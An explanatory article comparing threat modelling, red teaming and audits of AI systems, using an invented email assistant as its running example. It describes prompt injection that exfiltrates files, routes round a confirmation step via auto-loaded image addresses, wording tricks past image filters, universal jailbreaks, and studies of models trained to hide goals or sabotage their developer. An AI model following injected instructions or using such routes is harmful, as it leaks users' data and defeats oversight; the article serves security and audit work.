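# Finding the risks of AI systems by audit, red teaming and threat modelling

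## The three methods and the question each answers

Threat modelling, red teaming and auditing are methods for finding what can go wrong with an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Engineers, soldiers and accountants developed them separately before anyone applied them to AI. A threat modeller works from a description of the system and asks what could go wrong. A red team attacks the system to find out how it fails in practice. An auditor checks whether the system and the organisation behind it meet requirements set in advance.

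In practice, people mix these terms up. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen says a team at a civil-society governance lab reviewed hundreds of assessment efforts and found that people sometimes used "red teaming", "auditing", "evaluation" and "impact assessment" as synonyms, and sometimes used one of them for very different activities. Bogen worries that legislators who leave the terms vague will pass laws that appear to meet their goals but miss them.

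### The model, the system and an example

A model is the trained network that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A system is the model together with its tools, data, filters, interface and users. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes most AI systems as one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software, and notes that attackers target the weakest point, whichever layer it is in. A system can be vulnerable even if each component is secure, because the components interact. Engineers can also build a secure system around an insecure model by adding the right safeguards (measures to prevent, limit or reveal a failure). *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) says that auditors, too, must account for failures that start outside the model or where subsystems connect.

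The following example and its numbers are invented. A company gives its staff an email assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the company's files and can send messages. The assistant is an agent, meaning it takes actions through tools, often several in a row, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. Its designers intend it to send nothing outside the company until the user confirms the message. Every year it receives 1,000 hostile emails, each containing text that an outsider wrote to make it do something its user never asked for.

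The outsider uses prompt injection, placing instructions in text the system reads in the hope that the model will follow them as if they came from its user. An invoice might contain an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to find the payroll file and send it to an outside address. The user doesn't see this instruction, but the model receives it as text along with the user's request and may fail to distinguish the two. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should make it refuse, and the person typing it is usually the one who wants the forbidden result. For example, an employee might get the assistant to write a fraudulent email by presenting the request as a scene from a novel.

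Thousands of other companies might use the same model. Whether the line in the invoice leads to a leaked payroll file also depends on facts about the system, such as which files this assistant can open and whether the confirmation step works.

### Threat modelling

A threat model is a systematic list of the ways someone could attack a system or the system could fail. Threat modellers work from a description of the system's parts, often a diagram of how data move between them, so they can start before anyone has written any code. The designers then decide what to do about each entry on the list. For the email assistant, a threat modeller would follow an email from its arrival, see that a stranger's words reach a model that can search files and send messages, and write down that a stranger could use it to extract a file. The modeller cannot tell from the diagram whether the model would obey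 the stranger.

The US Department of Defense made early attempts to formalise threat modelling in the late 1970s and early 1980s, according to the history in *AegisShield* (2025). The best-known version came from Microsoft. In *The threats to our products*, an internal memo dated 1 April 1999, Kohnfelder and Garg urged every product team to identify threats during the design phase, using a checklist of six threat types called STRIDE. Attack trees, which break an attacker's goal down into steps, are a little older. In *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling*, Shostack points to a 1994 textbook by Ed Amoroso.

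People who are not security specialists can take part in threat modelling. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025) explains that Microsoft wanted a tool for its own designers and programmers. Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008) describes the resulting method as usable by non-experts and reports that the company applied it to all products with significant security or privacy risks.

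### Red teaming

A red team attacks a system as an adversary would, to find failures that happen in practice. It needs a running system, an adversary to imitate and an agreement about what the attackers may do, which security professionals call rules of engagement. It delivers a record of the attacks that worked, ideally with enough detail for the developers to repeat them. To test the email assistant, a red team would send hostile emails to a test copy and check whether a file leaves the company.

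The attackers may be the developer's own staff, hired specialists or members of the public. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an online exercise in autumn 2024 open to any US resident aged 18 or over. The 457 people who enrolled tried to make three language models misbehave in set scenarios. In one, the goal was to get a meal planner to give harmful advice about food, and in another it was to get a film guide to reveal spoilers.

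*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, ran simulations in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency applied the idea to computing in the 1980s, with teams that played the attacker against classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work. The paper criticises AI companies for since narrowing the practice to finding flaws in finished models, when older red teams also challenged the plan and its assumptions before anyone built anything. It has a point about the history, but the narrower sense is now the common one in AI.

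Penetration testing is the method closest to red teaming. A penetration tester shows that an attacker can exploit a weakness, what damage would follow and how to repair it. Penetration testers have traditionally examined networks, servers and access rights, while AI red teams more often examine the model's outputs and actions. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) proposes that a red-team scenario becomes a penetration-test finding once the testers have shown a feasible route for the attacker's influence and linked the resulting behaviour to a failure of the system's intended function. For example, if a red-teamer pastes an instruction into the email assistant's model and the model replies that it will send the payroll file, that is a red-team result. It is also a penetration-test finding if an email from outside makes the file leave the company.

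The two trades have so far overlapped very little. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on the older practice of red teaming in computer security. None of the security papers recorded a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning for or exploiting weaknesses in the ordinary software. A system like the email assistant needs testing of both its AI components and its ordinary software.

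A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a fixed scoring rule, which lets researchers run the same test on many models. Human red-teamers adapt their attacks, so when one hostile email fails, they write a different one. Automation has made this distinction less clear, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes, because a program that runs prepared attacks on a model looks much like a benchmark. The same paper quotes Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describing red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before automated, quantitative tests. On that view, a red team discovers a kind of failure, and a benchmark built afterwards measures how common it is.

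### Conformance audits

A conformance audit is an independent, documented check of whether a system or organisation meets stated criteria. The criteria may come from a standard, a law, or a company's own policy or public claims. The auditor starts from these criteria, gathers evidence from records, interviews and tests, and reports to people who cannot inspect the system themselves. For the email assistant, one criterion could be that no message leaves the company without the user's confirmation. An auditor might check the logs for a confirmation beside each outgoing message and find out who can switch the confirmation step off. Under that criterion, the auditor would have no reason to object if the assistant sent the payroll file to the wrong colleague, because the message would stay inside the company.

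AI auditing descends from financial auditing and quality auditing. In financial auditing, outside accountants examine a company's books so that investors need not take the management's word for them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses this as one of its models for checking the leading AI companies. It cites the US body that sets standards for the auditors of public companies and inspects audit firms, which Congress established through the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. In quality auditing, the auditor examines how an organisation runs its processes. The main guidance is the fourth edition of *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the international standards body ISO. It covers both internal and external audits, according to BSI (2026), which publishes it in Britain.

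Writers on AI tend to be stricter about independence. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) adopts a definition by Abeba Birhane and colleagues of an audit as an independent assessment of a target against "articulated expectations", with the aim of accountability. By this definition, a thorough analysis of a system's performance is only part of an audit.

Brundage and colleagues separate four words that often run together:

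- **Verification** means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Checking the maker's statement that the email assistant logs every confirmation is verification.
- **Evaluation** means measuring, characterising or analysing the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that operates it. Counting how often the assistant obeys hostile emails is evaluation, and so is most red teaming.
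- **Assessment** is the umbrella term for work that involves verification, evaluation or both.
- **An audit** is a particular kind of assessment, in which a qualified party systematically examines evidence in order to assure others that stated information is accurate or that an organisation meets the applicable standards.

A red team's results can therefore serve as evidence in an audit, but an audit also requires someone to compare them with a criterion. Some audits deserve more confidence than others, which is why Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels.

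### Alignment audits

"Alignment" is the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. An alignment audit is an investigation of what a model tends to do, including any aims it may be hiding. Despite the name, it does not involve checking the model against a standard. Anthropic carried out an alignment audit of its model Claude Opus 4 before release. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes that audit as a systematic investigation of the model's propensities, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hidden goals. The investigators worked for Anthropic and were looking for things that nobody had specified.

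In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often such investigations succeed. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, then trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which gave the model varied texts to continue. In a smaller test, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a human and an automated agent examine three models that Anthropic's researchers had trained to sabotage the company, along with two harmless ones. The pair identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models,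 though the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal anything.

These figures are detection rates. If investigators find nothing in an alignment audit, how reassuring that is depends on how good they are at searching. An auditor who reports conformance, by contrast, has checked the evidence against each of the criteria and found them all met.

Legislators can easily miss the difference. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent without separating the things people mean by it. A policymaker who demands an "alignment audit" on that basis has no principled way to tell which methods it requires, even though searching for demographic bias has little in common with testing whether a model can copy itself.

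### A bias audit without a pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144 illustrates the effects of loose wording. It bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has done a "bias audit" within the past year and the employer has published a summary. At a minimum, the auditor must calculate the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, or gives them high scores. The auditor must then divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

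The New York law has no such threshold. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the official guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says that the law does not require "any specific actions based on the results" of an audit. An employer can therefore publish a ratio that suggests a disparate impact, keep using the tool, and still comply with this law, though other laws against discrimination apply.

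Some public accounts described the audits differently. Gerchick and colleagues quote early news coverage reporting that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", and a vendor who wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The researchers collected 116 audits that employers and vendors had published by early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio fell below 0.8, but Local Law 144 itself did not require employers to stop using those tools.

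The word "bias" is also too broad for what the law requires. *Null Compliance* (2024) uses "disparate impact audit" instead, because the required calculations capture one type of bias and cover only race and gender. Auditors can do more, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets out criteria for the same law that also cover governance and risk assessment. But an employer who wants the cheapest audit can buy the minimum and still say that an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias. Critics call this "audit washing", the use of an audit to lend credibility to an inadequate system.

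The city has struggled to enforce even the minimum. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the enforcing agency. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and cited poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance.

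## How threat modelling lists the ways a system can be attacked or fail

Threat modelling usually follows the procedure Microsoft built around STRIDE. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2013) divides this procedure into four steps. The modeller draws a diagram of how data move through the system, matches each part of the diagram to the types of threat it is open to, identifies the specific threats, and writes them down. Many modellers also draw attack trees for the worst threats and rank the threats by impact and likelihood. The email assistant is small enough for all of this to be done by hand.

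### The diagram and its assumptions

A data-flow diagram has four kinds of element. External entities are the people and outside systems that interact with the system, processes are running software, data stores hold information, and data flows connect the other three. In the email assistant's diagram, the external entities are outside correspondents and the employee who uses the assistant. The processes are the assistant and a sending program that shows the employee each message addressed outside the company and waits for confirmation. The data stores are the mailbox and the company's files.

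Nine data flows connect these parts. Correspondents' mail arrives in the mailbox. The assistant reads the mailbox, reads the files, takes requests from the employee and returns answers. To send a message, it passes a draft to the sending program, which shows it to the employee, receives confirmation and sends it.

The modeller then marks the trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. One boundary is at the mailbox, because anyone can send text to it. Another is between the assistant and the sending program. Once the assistant has read a stranger's email, the stranger may control what it drafts next, and the sending program can send that draft outside the company. This second boundary is easier to overlook, because the company installed the assistant itself and a modeller might well treat it as trusted.

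Next, the modeller states the assumptions behind the analysis. For the email assistant, they might assume that employees read a message before confirming it, that the assistant can send mail only through the sending program, and that an hour without the assistant would do the company little harm.

Much of what reaches the list depends on assumptions like these. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) examined 640 assumptions in 96 threat models of one system, a service that produces and delivers documents such as payslips and invoices. Students wrote 91 of the models and experienced practitioners wrote five. The modellers used about 59% of the assumptions to rule threats out, and they stated the effect on the list for only about 30%. About 9% of the assumptions referred to the attacker. The students had two and a half hours, which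 may have encouraged them to rule threats out, though modellers in companies also work to deadlines.

Van Landuyt and Joosen judged only 6.5% of the students' assumptions implausible, but 23 of the 91 students made at least one such assumption. One student, for example, assumed that a payslip or invoice contains nothing very sensitive. A single implausible assumption can remove a whole group of threats, and someone who reads only the finished list will not see that those threats are missing. Van Landuyt and Joosen therefore want modellers to record why they excluded a threat, so that they can bring it back if the assumption turns out to be wrong. They also point to a template by Shostack, which has space for the impact if an assumption is wrong and the name of whoever is following it up.

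### From STRIDE to a list

The six letters of STRIDE stand for the following threats:

- Spoofing is passing oneself off as another person or program.
- Tampering is changing data or software without permission.
- Repudiation is denying an action when nobody can prove it took place.
- Information disclosure is letting someone see what they should not.
- Denial of service is making the system unavailable to the people who need it.
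- Elevation of privilege is gaining powers that the system should have withheld.

Not every type applies to every element. For instance, an external entity such as a customer can be impersonated or can deny having done something, but the modeller does not check it for tampering. The table applies Scandariato and colleagues' matching rules to the email assistant.

| Kind of element | In the email assistant | Threat types to consider | Combinations |
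|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | Outside correspondents, the employee | Spoofing, repudiation | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Process | The assistant, the sending program | All six | 2 × 6 = 12 |
| Data store | The mailbox, the company's files | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Data flow | The nine flows | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 9 × 3 = 27 |

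That makes 49 combinations for a very simple product, and each can yield several threats. For each kind of combination, the STRIDE handbook provides a tree of typical threats to use as a checklist. Scandariato and colleagues observed student teams whose diagrams had about 14 elements on average, one fewer than the email assistant's. The researchers calculated that a team working through every element of its diagram would have had to list 214 threats on average. The teams avoided this by letting one element stand for all others of its kind, a shortcut the handbook recommends.

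For the email assistant, a short list might contain these five threats:

1. An outsider hides an instruction in an email, and the assistant sends a confidential file outside the company (information disclosure).
2. An outsider poses as a supplier, and the assistant passes false bank details to the employee as genuine (spoofing).
3. Someone plants misleading text in a shared file, and the assistant repeats it in its answers (tampering).
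4. A message leaves the company, and the log does not show who confirmed it (repudiation).
5. An employee gets the assistant to open a file that the employee has no right to see (elevation of privilege).

The hidden instruction could equally go under elevation of privilege, since it lets the stranger use the assistant's access to files. The label matters little as long as the threat is on the list. Denial of service has no entry, on the assumption that an hour without the assistant does little harm. If the company later lets the assistant handle urgent orders, someone will have to remember that assumption and reconsider threats such as an outsider flooding the assistant with enormous attachments.

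### The attack tree and its arithmetic

The hidden instruction is the most serious of the five, so it is worth breaking down further with an attack tree. The tree has the attacker's goal at the top. Below the goal, the modeller separates steps that must all succeed from alternatives, any one of which is enough.

- A confidential file leaves the company. This takes both of the following:
  - The assistant follows the stranger's instruction, which could arrive in any one of these places:
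    - hidden text in the body of an email
    - an attachment
  - The contents of the file get out, by either of these routes:
    - the employee confirms the message without noticing what is in it
    - the contents leave by a route that the confirmation step does not cover

When every step must succeed, the modeller multiplies the probabilities. Suppose that the model follows the instruction in 2% of hostile emails and that confirmation stops 90% of the resulting messages. For the year's 1,000 hostile emails, that gives:

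- without confirmation, 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 expected leaks a year
- with confirmation, 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 2 expected leaks a year

The confirmation step removes nine-tenths of the expected leaks, but that still leaves two a year, which is a lot for payroll files. If the emails succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The 90% therefore has to be the share of attack-produced messages that employees stop. An employee who catches nine in ten stray messages might catch far fewer if an attacker has worded them to look like routine replies. The calculation also assumes that the last branch of the tree is closed, meaning that there is no way around the confirmation step.

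An attacker who can choose between routes will take the one most likely to work, so the modeller uses the highest probability among them. If several attackers each try a different route, the modeller adds up the expected number of successes for each route.

Both percentages are guesses until somebody tests them. If the model followed 5% of the emails and confirmation stopped only half of the messages, the same tree would give 25 leaks a year. The tree at least shows the designers which two numbers they need to measure.

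Many modellers rank threats on coarse scales instead of using percentages. One common scheme scores likelihood and impact from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and multiplies them. A payroll file leak that is expected twice a year would score 3 for both, giving the maximum of 9. A missing log entry might score 2 for impact and 1 for likelihood, giving 2, so the designers would start with the payroll file.

### What AI adds to the list

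In ordinary software, programmers can keep commands and data apart. A well-built database treats whatever a customer types into the name field as a name, even if it looks like a command. Prompt injection works because a language model has no such separation, so any data that flows into the model could also act as a command. STRIDE fits this poorly because its table has the modeller check the flow from the mailbox to the assistant for tampering, but a hostile email arrives exactly as its sender wrote it.

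Other additions cover the data, tools and memory around the model. An attacker can poison the model's training data or the documents it looks up while answering. If the model can use tools, a wrong output can become an action. Memory that persists between sessions can carry an attacker's instruction into conversations that the attacker never sees.

Security organisations catalogue these threats so that modellers don't have to rediscover them. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a regularly updated knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. OWASP, a foundation for software security, publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications that use language models. Prompt injection is first on the list, which also includes poisoned data and models, weaknesses in third-party components, and "excessive agency", which means giving a system more power to act than is safe.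 In December 2025 OWASP added a separate list of ten risks for agents.

A catalogue describes kinds of threat, but the modeller still has to work out which ones apply to a given system and how they would harm its owner. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) criticises the OWASP lists and similar guidance for leaving this work to the modeller, and offers its own method as a remedy. Another framework, MAESTRO, divides an AI system into seven layers for the modeller to search in turn: the model, data, the software that runs the agents, infrastructure, monitoring, security and compliance, and the other agents around the system.

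In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) used MAESTRO on a Google payments protocol that lets a shopping agent pay on a user's behalf. The protocol uses digital signatures so that nobody can alter an order once the user or the agent has signed it. The researchers listed 48 threats, many of which take effect before anyone signs. In one scenario, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The merchant's catalogue includes a statement that such a purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and the agent writes that figure into the order. The user approves it to leave some headroom at checkout, and the merchant charges $80 with every signature valid.

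Aviv and colleagues also found that the list of threats depends on how a company puts the parts together. They compared five ways of deploying the protocol, and some threats were absent in one, present in another and worse in a third. For example, if the buyer's and the seller's agents use the same tool server, whoever controls that server can interfere with both sides of a sale.

To rank the threats, the researchers averaged a standard severity score for software flaws with a score for traits such as autonomy and tool use. They then multiplied the average by 0.97 because the attacks had been demonstrated but had not occurred in real deployments. Misleading text like that in the camera example scored 8.3 on the first scale and 6.5 on the second, which gives 7.4 × 0.97, or about 7.2 out of 10. Eight of the 48 threats scored 7 or more in at least one deployment. When eight outside raters scored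 a sample of the threats, their severity bands matched the original rater's in 111 of 120 cases. This suggests that people apply the scoring rules consistently, but they could all be wrong about the danger. The researchers then built working attacks for the eight highest-scoring threats on their own test system.

### MATRA and the OpenClaw case

In Van hamme and colleagues' method, the modeller first asks the system's owner which losses would hurt most, then builds an attack tree backwards from each loss to the places where an attack could start. They tried this on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can run commands, browse the web, handle files and send messages. In their example, a developer who single-handedly runs an online booking service lets OpenClaw answer customers' emails and gives it access to the live customer database. They identified nine harmful scenarios and rated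 eight as high-impact.

One scenario resembles the email assistant's main threat. A malicious customer sends a support email with hidden instructions in an attachment, and the agent looks up other customers' records and sends them out. For the attack to succeed, the email has to redirect the agent and the data have to leave the system. For each route to either step, the modeller compares the attacker's skill with the skill required, then judges how likely the route is to work against the existing safeguards. The modeller takes the likelihood of each step from its most promising route, and the likelihood of the whole attack from its least likely step. In the default setup, the scenario scored 9 on the 1-to-9 scale above.

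The obvious safeguard, running the agent's commands in a sealed environment with no network access, left the score at 9. It blocks one way out, but OpenClaw's messaging tool runs outside that environment, so the agent can still email the data. The agent can also put the data into the web address of an image in its reply to the developer, whose chat program fetches the image automatically and so sends the data to the attacker without a click. The score fell to 3 only with two safeguards together, a list of permitted email recipients and a filter that removes such image addresses from the agent's replies. The likelihood that the hidden instruction would redirect the agent stayed high throughout, because reading customers' emails is the agent's job.

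If the email assistant's window also loads images in this way, the last branch of the attack tree is open, and the confirmation step would not stop an attacker who uses that branch. With 2% of the emails still succeeding, the expected number of leaks would rise from 2 back to 20.

MATRA's rule for combining likelihoods suits ratings such as "low" and "high", which can't be multiplied sensibly, but it is crude where percentages are available. For the email assistant, the rule gives 2%, the smaller of 2% and 10%, which is ten times the 0.2% that multiplying them gives. Van hamme and colleagues point out that the rule may instead underestimate the risk when several moderately likely routes interact. They also acknowledge that the ratings rest on expert judgement, and suggest that results from red teaming could improve them.

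MATRA includes threats without an attacker. In one example, the developer asks OpenClaw to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent leaves the word "unpaid" out of its database command and cancels every old booking, including paid ones. All five entries on the email assistant's list involve an attacker, but the assistant could also easily attach the wrong file to an honest reply, and a busy employee could confirm it. Modellers using STRIDE look for someone with bad intentions, so this kind of failure is easy to miss.

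Companies that train the most capable models apply similar reasoning to harms far beyond one customer's deployment. For misuse, they start from a disaster, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and work back through the steps that a malicious person would have to complete. They then ask at which steps the model would help someone who would otherwise fail. For loss of control, they treat the model as the attacker. It would need aims that conflict with its developer's, the ability to act on them, and an opportunity to do so that monitoring does not catch. The developers choose tests and safeguards for the steps they consider most critical. They have much less data for these trees than a company could have for the email assistant's, because a company can count the hostile emails it receives in a year but has no such count for attempted catastrophes.

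### How much modellers miss

The best-known measurement of STRIDE's completeness concerns ordinary software. Scandariato and colleagues had 57 master's students analyse a newspaper publishing system. In the first two years of the study, 41 students worked in ten teams on a version with no security features. Two researchers then marked the threats each team found as valid or invalid and counted the applicable threats the team had overlooked.

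The teams' average precision, the share of listed threats that were valid, was 0.81. Their average recall, the share of existing threats that they found, was 0.36. So on average, about one in five of the threats a team listed was wrong, and the team missed nearly two-thirds of the existing threats. The teams found 1.8 valid threats an hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up.

Results varied widely around these averages. One team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent longer on the task did not find more threats. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and the researchers had the impression that the students did not realise how much they had missed.

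In the third year, 16 students in four teams analysed a version that already had safeguards for logging in and access rights. Precision was 0.76, recall was 0.31, and the rate was 0.5 valid threats an hour. With only four teams, the decline may be due to chance, but recall was low again.

Experts might do better than these students, but the students had more training than most users of the method at Microsoft, who reportedly had two hours at most. The researchers measured recall against STRIDE's own catalogue of threats, so the figure of 0.36 does not show how many real threats the catalogue lacks.

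Choosing a different version of STRIDE does not seem to help much. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) had 45 students go through the diagram either element by element or interaction by interaction. They found no significant difference between the two versions in precision or valid threats per hour, but could not show that the versions were equivalent. They did not compare recall, on which an earlier experiment had found a difference.

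Two studies from 2026 examine the same question for AI systems. Aviv and colleagues gave descriptions of their five payment deployments to STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to write STRIDE threats, and compared the results with their own catalogue. The tool fully covered 19 of the catalogue's 48 threats, partly covered 13 and missed 16. Two outside annotators judged all 16 missed threats to be valid and distinct.

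STRIDE-GPT did best on threats that resemble those to ordinary software. It missed one of the nine threats in which someone makes an action look like another party's. It missed four of the ten in which misleading content, like the catalogue text in the camera example, changes what the agent agrees to. The researchers ran the tool only once per deployment, so another run might have found more threats.

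All 124 threats that STRIDE-GPT produced matched something in the catalogue. This is weak evidence that the catalogue is complete, because the researchers wrote both the catalogue and the descriptions they gave the tool. A threat missing from both would not show up in the comparison.

The other study, *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), tested three published methods designed for AI on a real product much like the email assistant. The researchers worked with a small company whose system reads customers' emails and attachments and produces market reports. They applied the methods to the parts that use a language model and compared the results with OWASP's ten risks, nine of which were relevant. One method covered three of the nine and the other two covered four each.

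The technique that covered three risks builds on STRIDE, and it missed prompt injection in a system whose main input is other people's email. None of the three techniques covered excessive agency or weaknesses in bought-in components. The main threat to the email assistant depends partly on excessive agency, because a hidden instruction can leak the payroll file only if the assistant can open that file and send messages. The researchers studied a single system and counted a risk as covered only when the match was clear, so a more generous reading might raise the scores a little.

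The figures of 36%, two-thirds and four-ninths measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. The students' score is a share of STRIDE's checklist, STRIDE-GPT's includes partial matches with the researchers' own catalogue, and the three techniques needed to identify only one example of each broad category. The last test is the most lenient, which makes its result the most worrying. In all of these studies, the average or best result missed a substantial part of the reference list, and the reference lists may themselves be incomplete.

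### Threats on paper and changes to the design

The email assistant's list therefore leaves the company not yet knowing whether the main threat is real or, if it is, how often it succeeds. The company also can't tell from the five entries how many other threats are missing. One threat, a wrong file attached to an honest reply, was missing until the OpenClaw case suggested it, and nothing in the STRIDE procedure would have alerted the modeller to the gap.

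Defenders of threat modelling can accept all of this and reply that its purpose is to change designs early, when changes cost less. Mbaka and Tuma say organisations adopt such techniques to avoid costly security repairs after release. On this view, a list of a third of the threats is worth having if it leads designers to fix that third before anyone writes the code.

There is some evidence that the exercise improves designs. In the third year of the student study, Scandariato and colleagues compared the security requirements that teams wrote before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, all four teams had neglected how the system would verify users' identities, although the assignment asked for it. Afterwards, they required hard-to-guess passwords, protected transmission of login details, and sessions that expire. The researchers treat this finding as preliminary because there were only four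 teams and no comparison group, and the teams had also had more time to think.

The defenders' case is most convincing when a design change makes the unknown numbers irrelevant. If the email assistant cannot open payroll files, no hidden instruction can make it send one, whether the model follows the instructions in 2% of hostile emails or 50%. If it can write only to addresses on an approved list, most strangers lose the simplest way of getting a file out, which is to have the assistant email it to them. Both changes take little work before the assistant is built.

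But some risky features are the reason for having the product. A sales department has little use for an assistant that isn't allowed to read strangers' emails, and an assistant that can't open confidential files can't help the people who work with them. A company that wants to keep those features needs to have someone send the model hostile emails to measure how often it follows their instructions and how often employees catch the result.

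## How red teaming finds failures by attacking the system

After threat modelling, the company that owns the email assistant could only guess that the model follows the instructions in 2% of hostile emails and that confirmation stops 90% of the resulting messages. A red team can observe what happens by attacking a working copy of the assistant. How much the company learns depends on choices it makes with the red team before anyone writes a hostile email.

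### Planning the campaign

The company and the red team first agree on a goal and on the attacker to imitate. For the email assistant, the goal could be to get a confidential file out of the company, and the attacker could be an outsider who can only send email. Microsoft's AI red team, which had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, picks its goals by starting from possible real-world harms and working back to the ways an adversary could cause them. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) say this produces more useful findings than starting from attack techniques.

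Next, they decide what the testers can access. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-off OpenAI faces when it brings in outside experts. Testing an early model without safeguards shows what the model is capable of, but the findings may be out of date by release. A released product has all its safeguards and monitoring, but users may run into a failure before the testers do. The email assistant's testers need the complete system, including the sending program and the window that displays the assistant's answers. With the model alone, they could not find out whether that window loads images automatically, which would open a way around the confirmation step.

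Developers choose testers according to what they want to test. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised areas such as natural science, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 it focused more on misinformation and bias. Outsiders have knowledge that the developer's staff lack, and they have less reason to play down what they find. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5 described more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 external testers.

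OpenAI also varies its instructions to testers. Those looking for unknown risks can explore freely, while those checking a known risk may get a list of topics, a threat model and a set format for their findings.

### From an attempt to a finding

A tester writes a hostile email, watches what the assistant does with it, changes the wording and tries again. After each attempt, someone has to judge whether the attack succeeded. This is easy for the email assistant, because a program can check whether a marked test file has arrived at an outside address. It is much harder to judge whether a chatbot's answer would help someone make a weapon. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that AI judges work well for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, where the team has relied on human experts.

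Testers repeat a successful attack because a model can respond differently to the same input, so a single success may be a fluke. Suppose one of their emails gets the assistant to send out the payroll file, while a tester plays an employee who confirms everything. They send the same email to 50 fresh copies of the assistant, and 20 of them send out the file. The developers can now reproduce the failure, and the testers have measured a 40% success rate for that email.

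Severity is a separate judgement, and people can disagree about it even after seeing the outputs. SecurityWeek describes a dispute over a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some had not come from that model and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. The company was judging its own product, but a jailbreak that yields only public information is less serious than one that yields working instructions for causing harm.

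The testers then write up each finding. OpenAI usually asks for the input and output, the category of harm, a risk level and the reasons for it. The developers try to fix the problem, and the testers attack again. Microsoft ran several such rounds on its Phi-3 models. In the retest, the testers should vary the attack as well as repeat it, because the developers may have blocked one wording and left the weakness in place. OpenAI's testers got past DALL-E's safeguards against sexual images by changing the wording to use "visual synonyms", which are requests for innocent things that look like explicit ones. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release.

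### Experts, the public and programs

Experts are best at attacks that need specialised knowledge or several different steps. In one Microsoft operation, testers used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of a product's internal functions. They then planted an instruction that made the system write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. In another, they found that a malicious video file could exploit an outdated component in a video-processing product to reach internal resources. That attack didn't involve the model, so a tester who knew only about language models would probably have missed it.

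Experts also look for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable methods that keep working through the many exchanges a harmful project would need. Davies leads a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that has tested such attacks with most of the leading AI companies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given after the team's work on GPT-5, Davies reported that the team had succeeded against every leading model it tested, though improved safeguards had made the work much harder.

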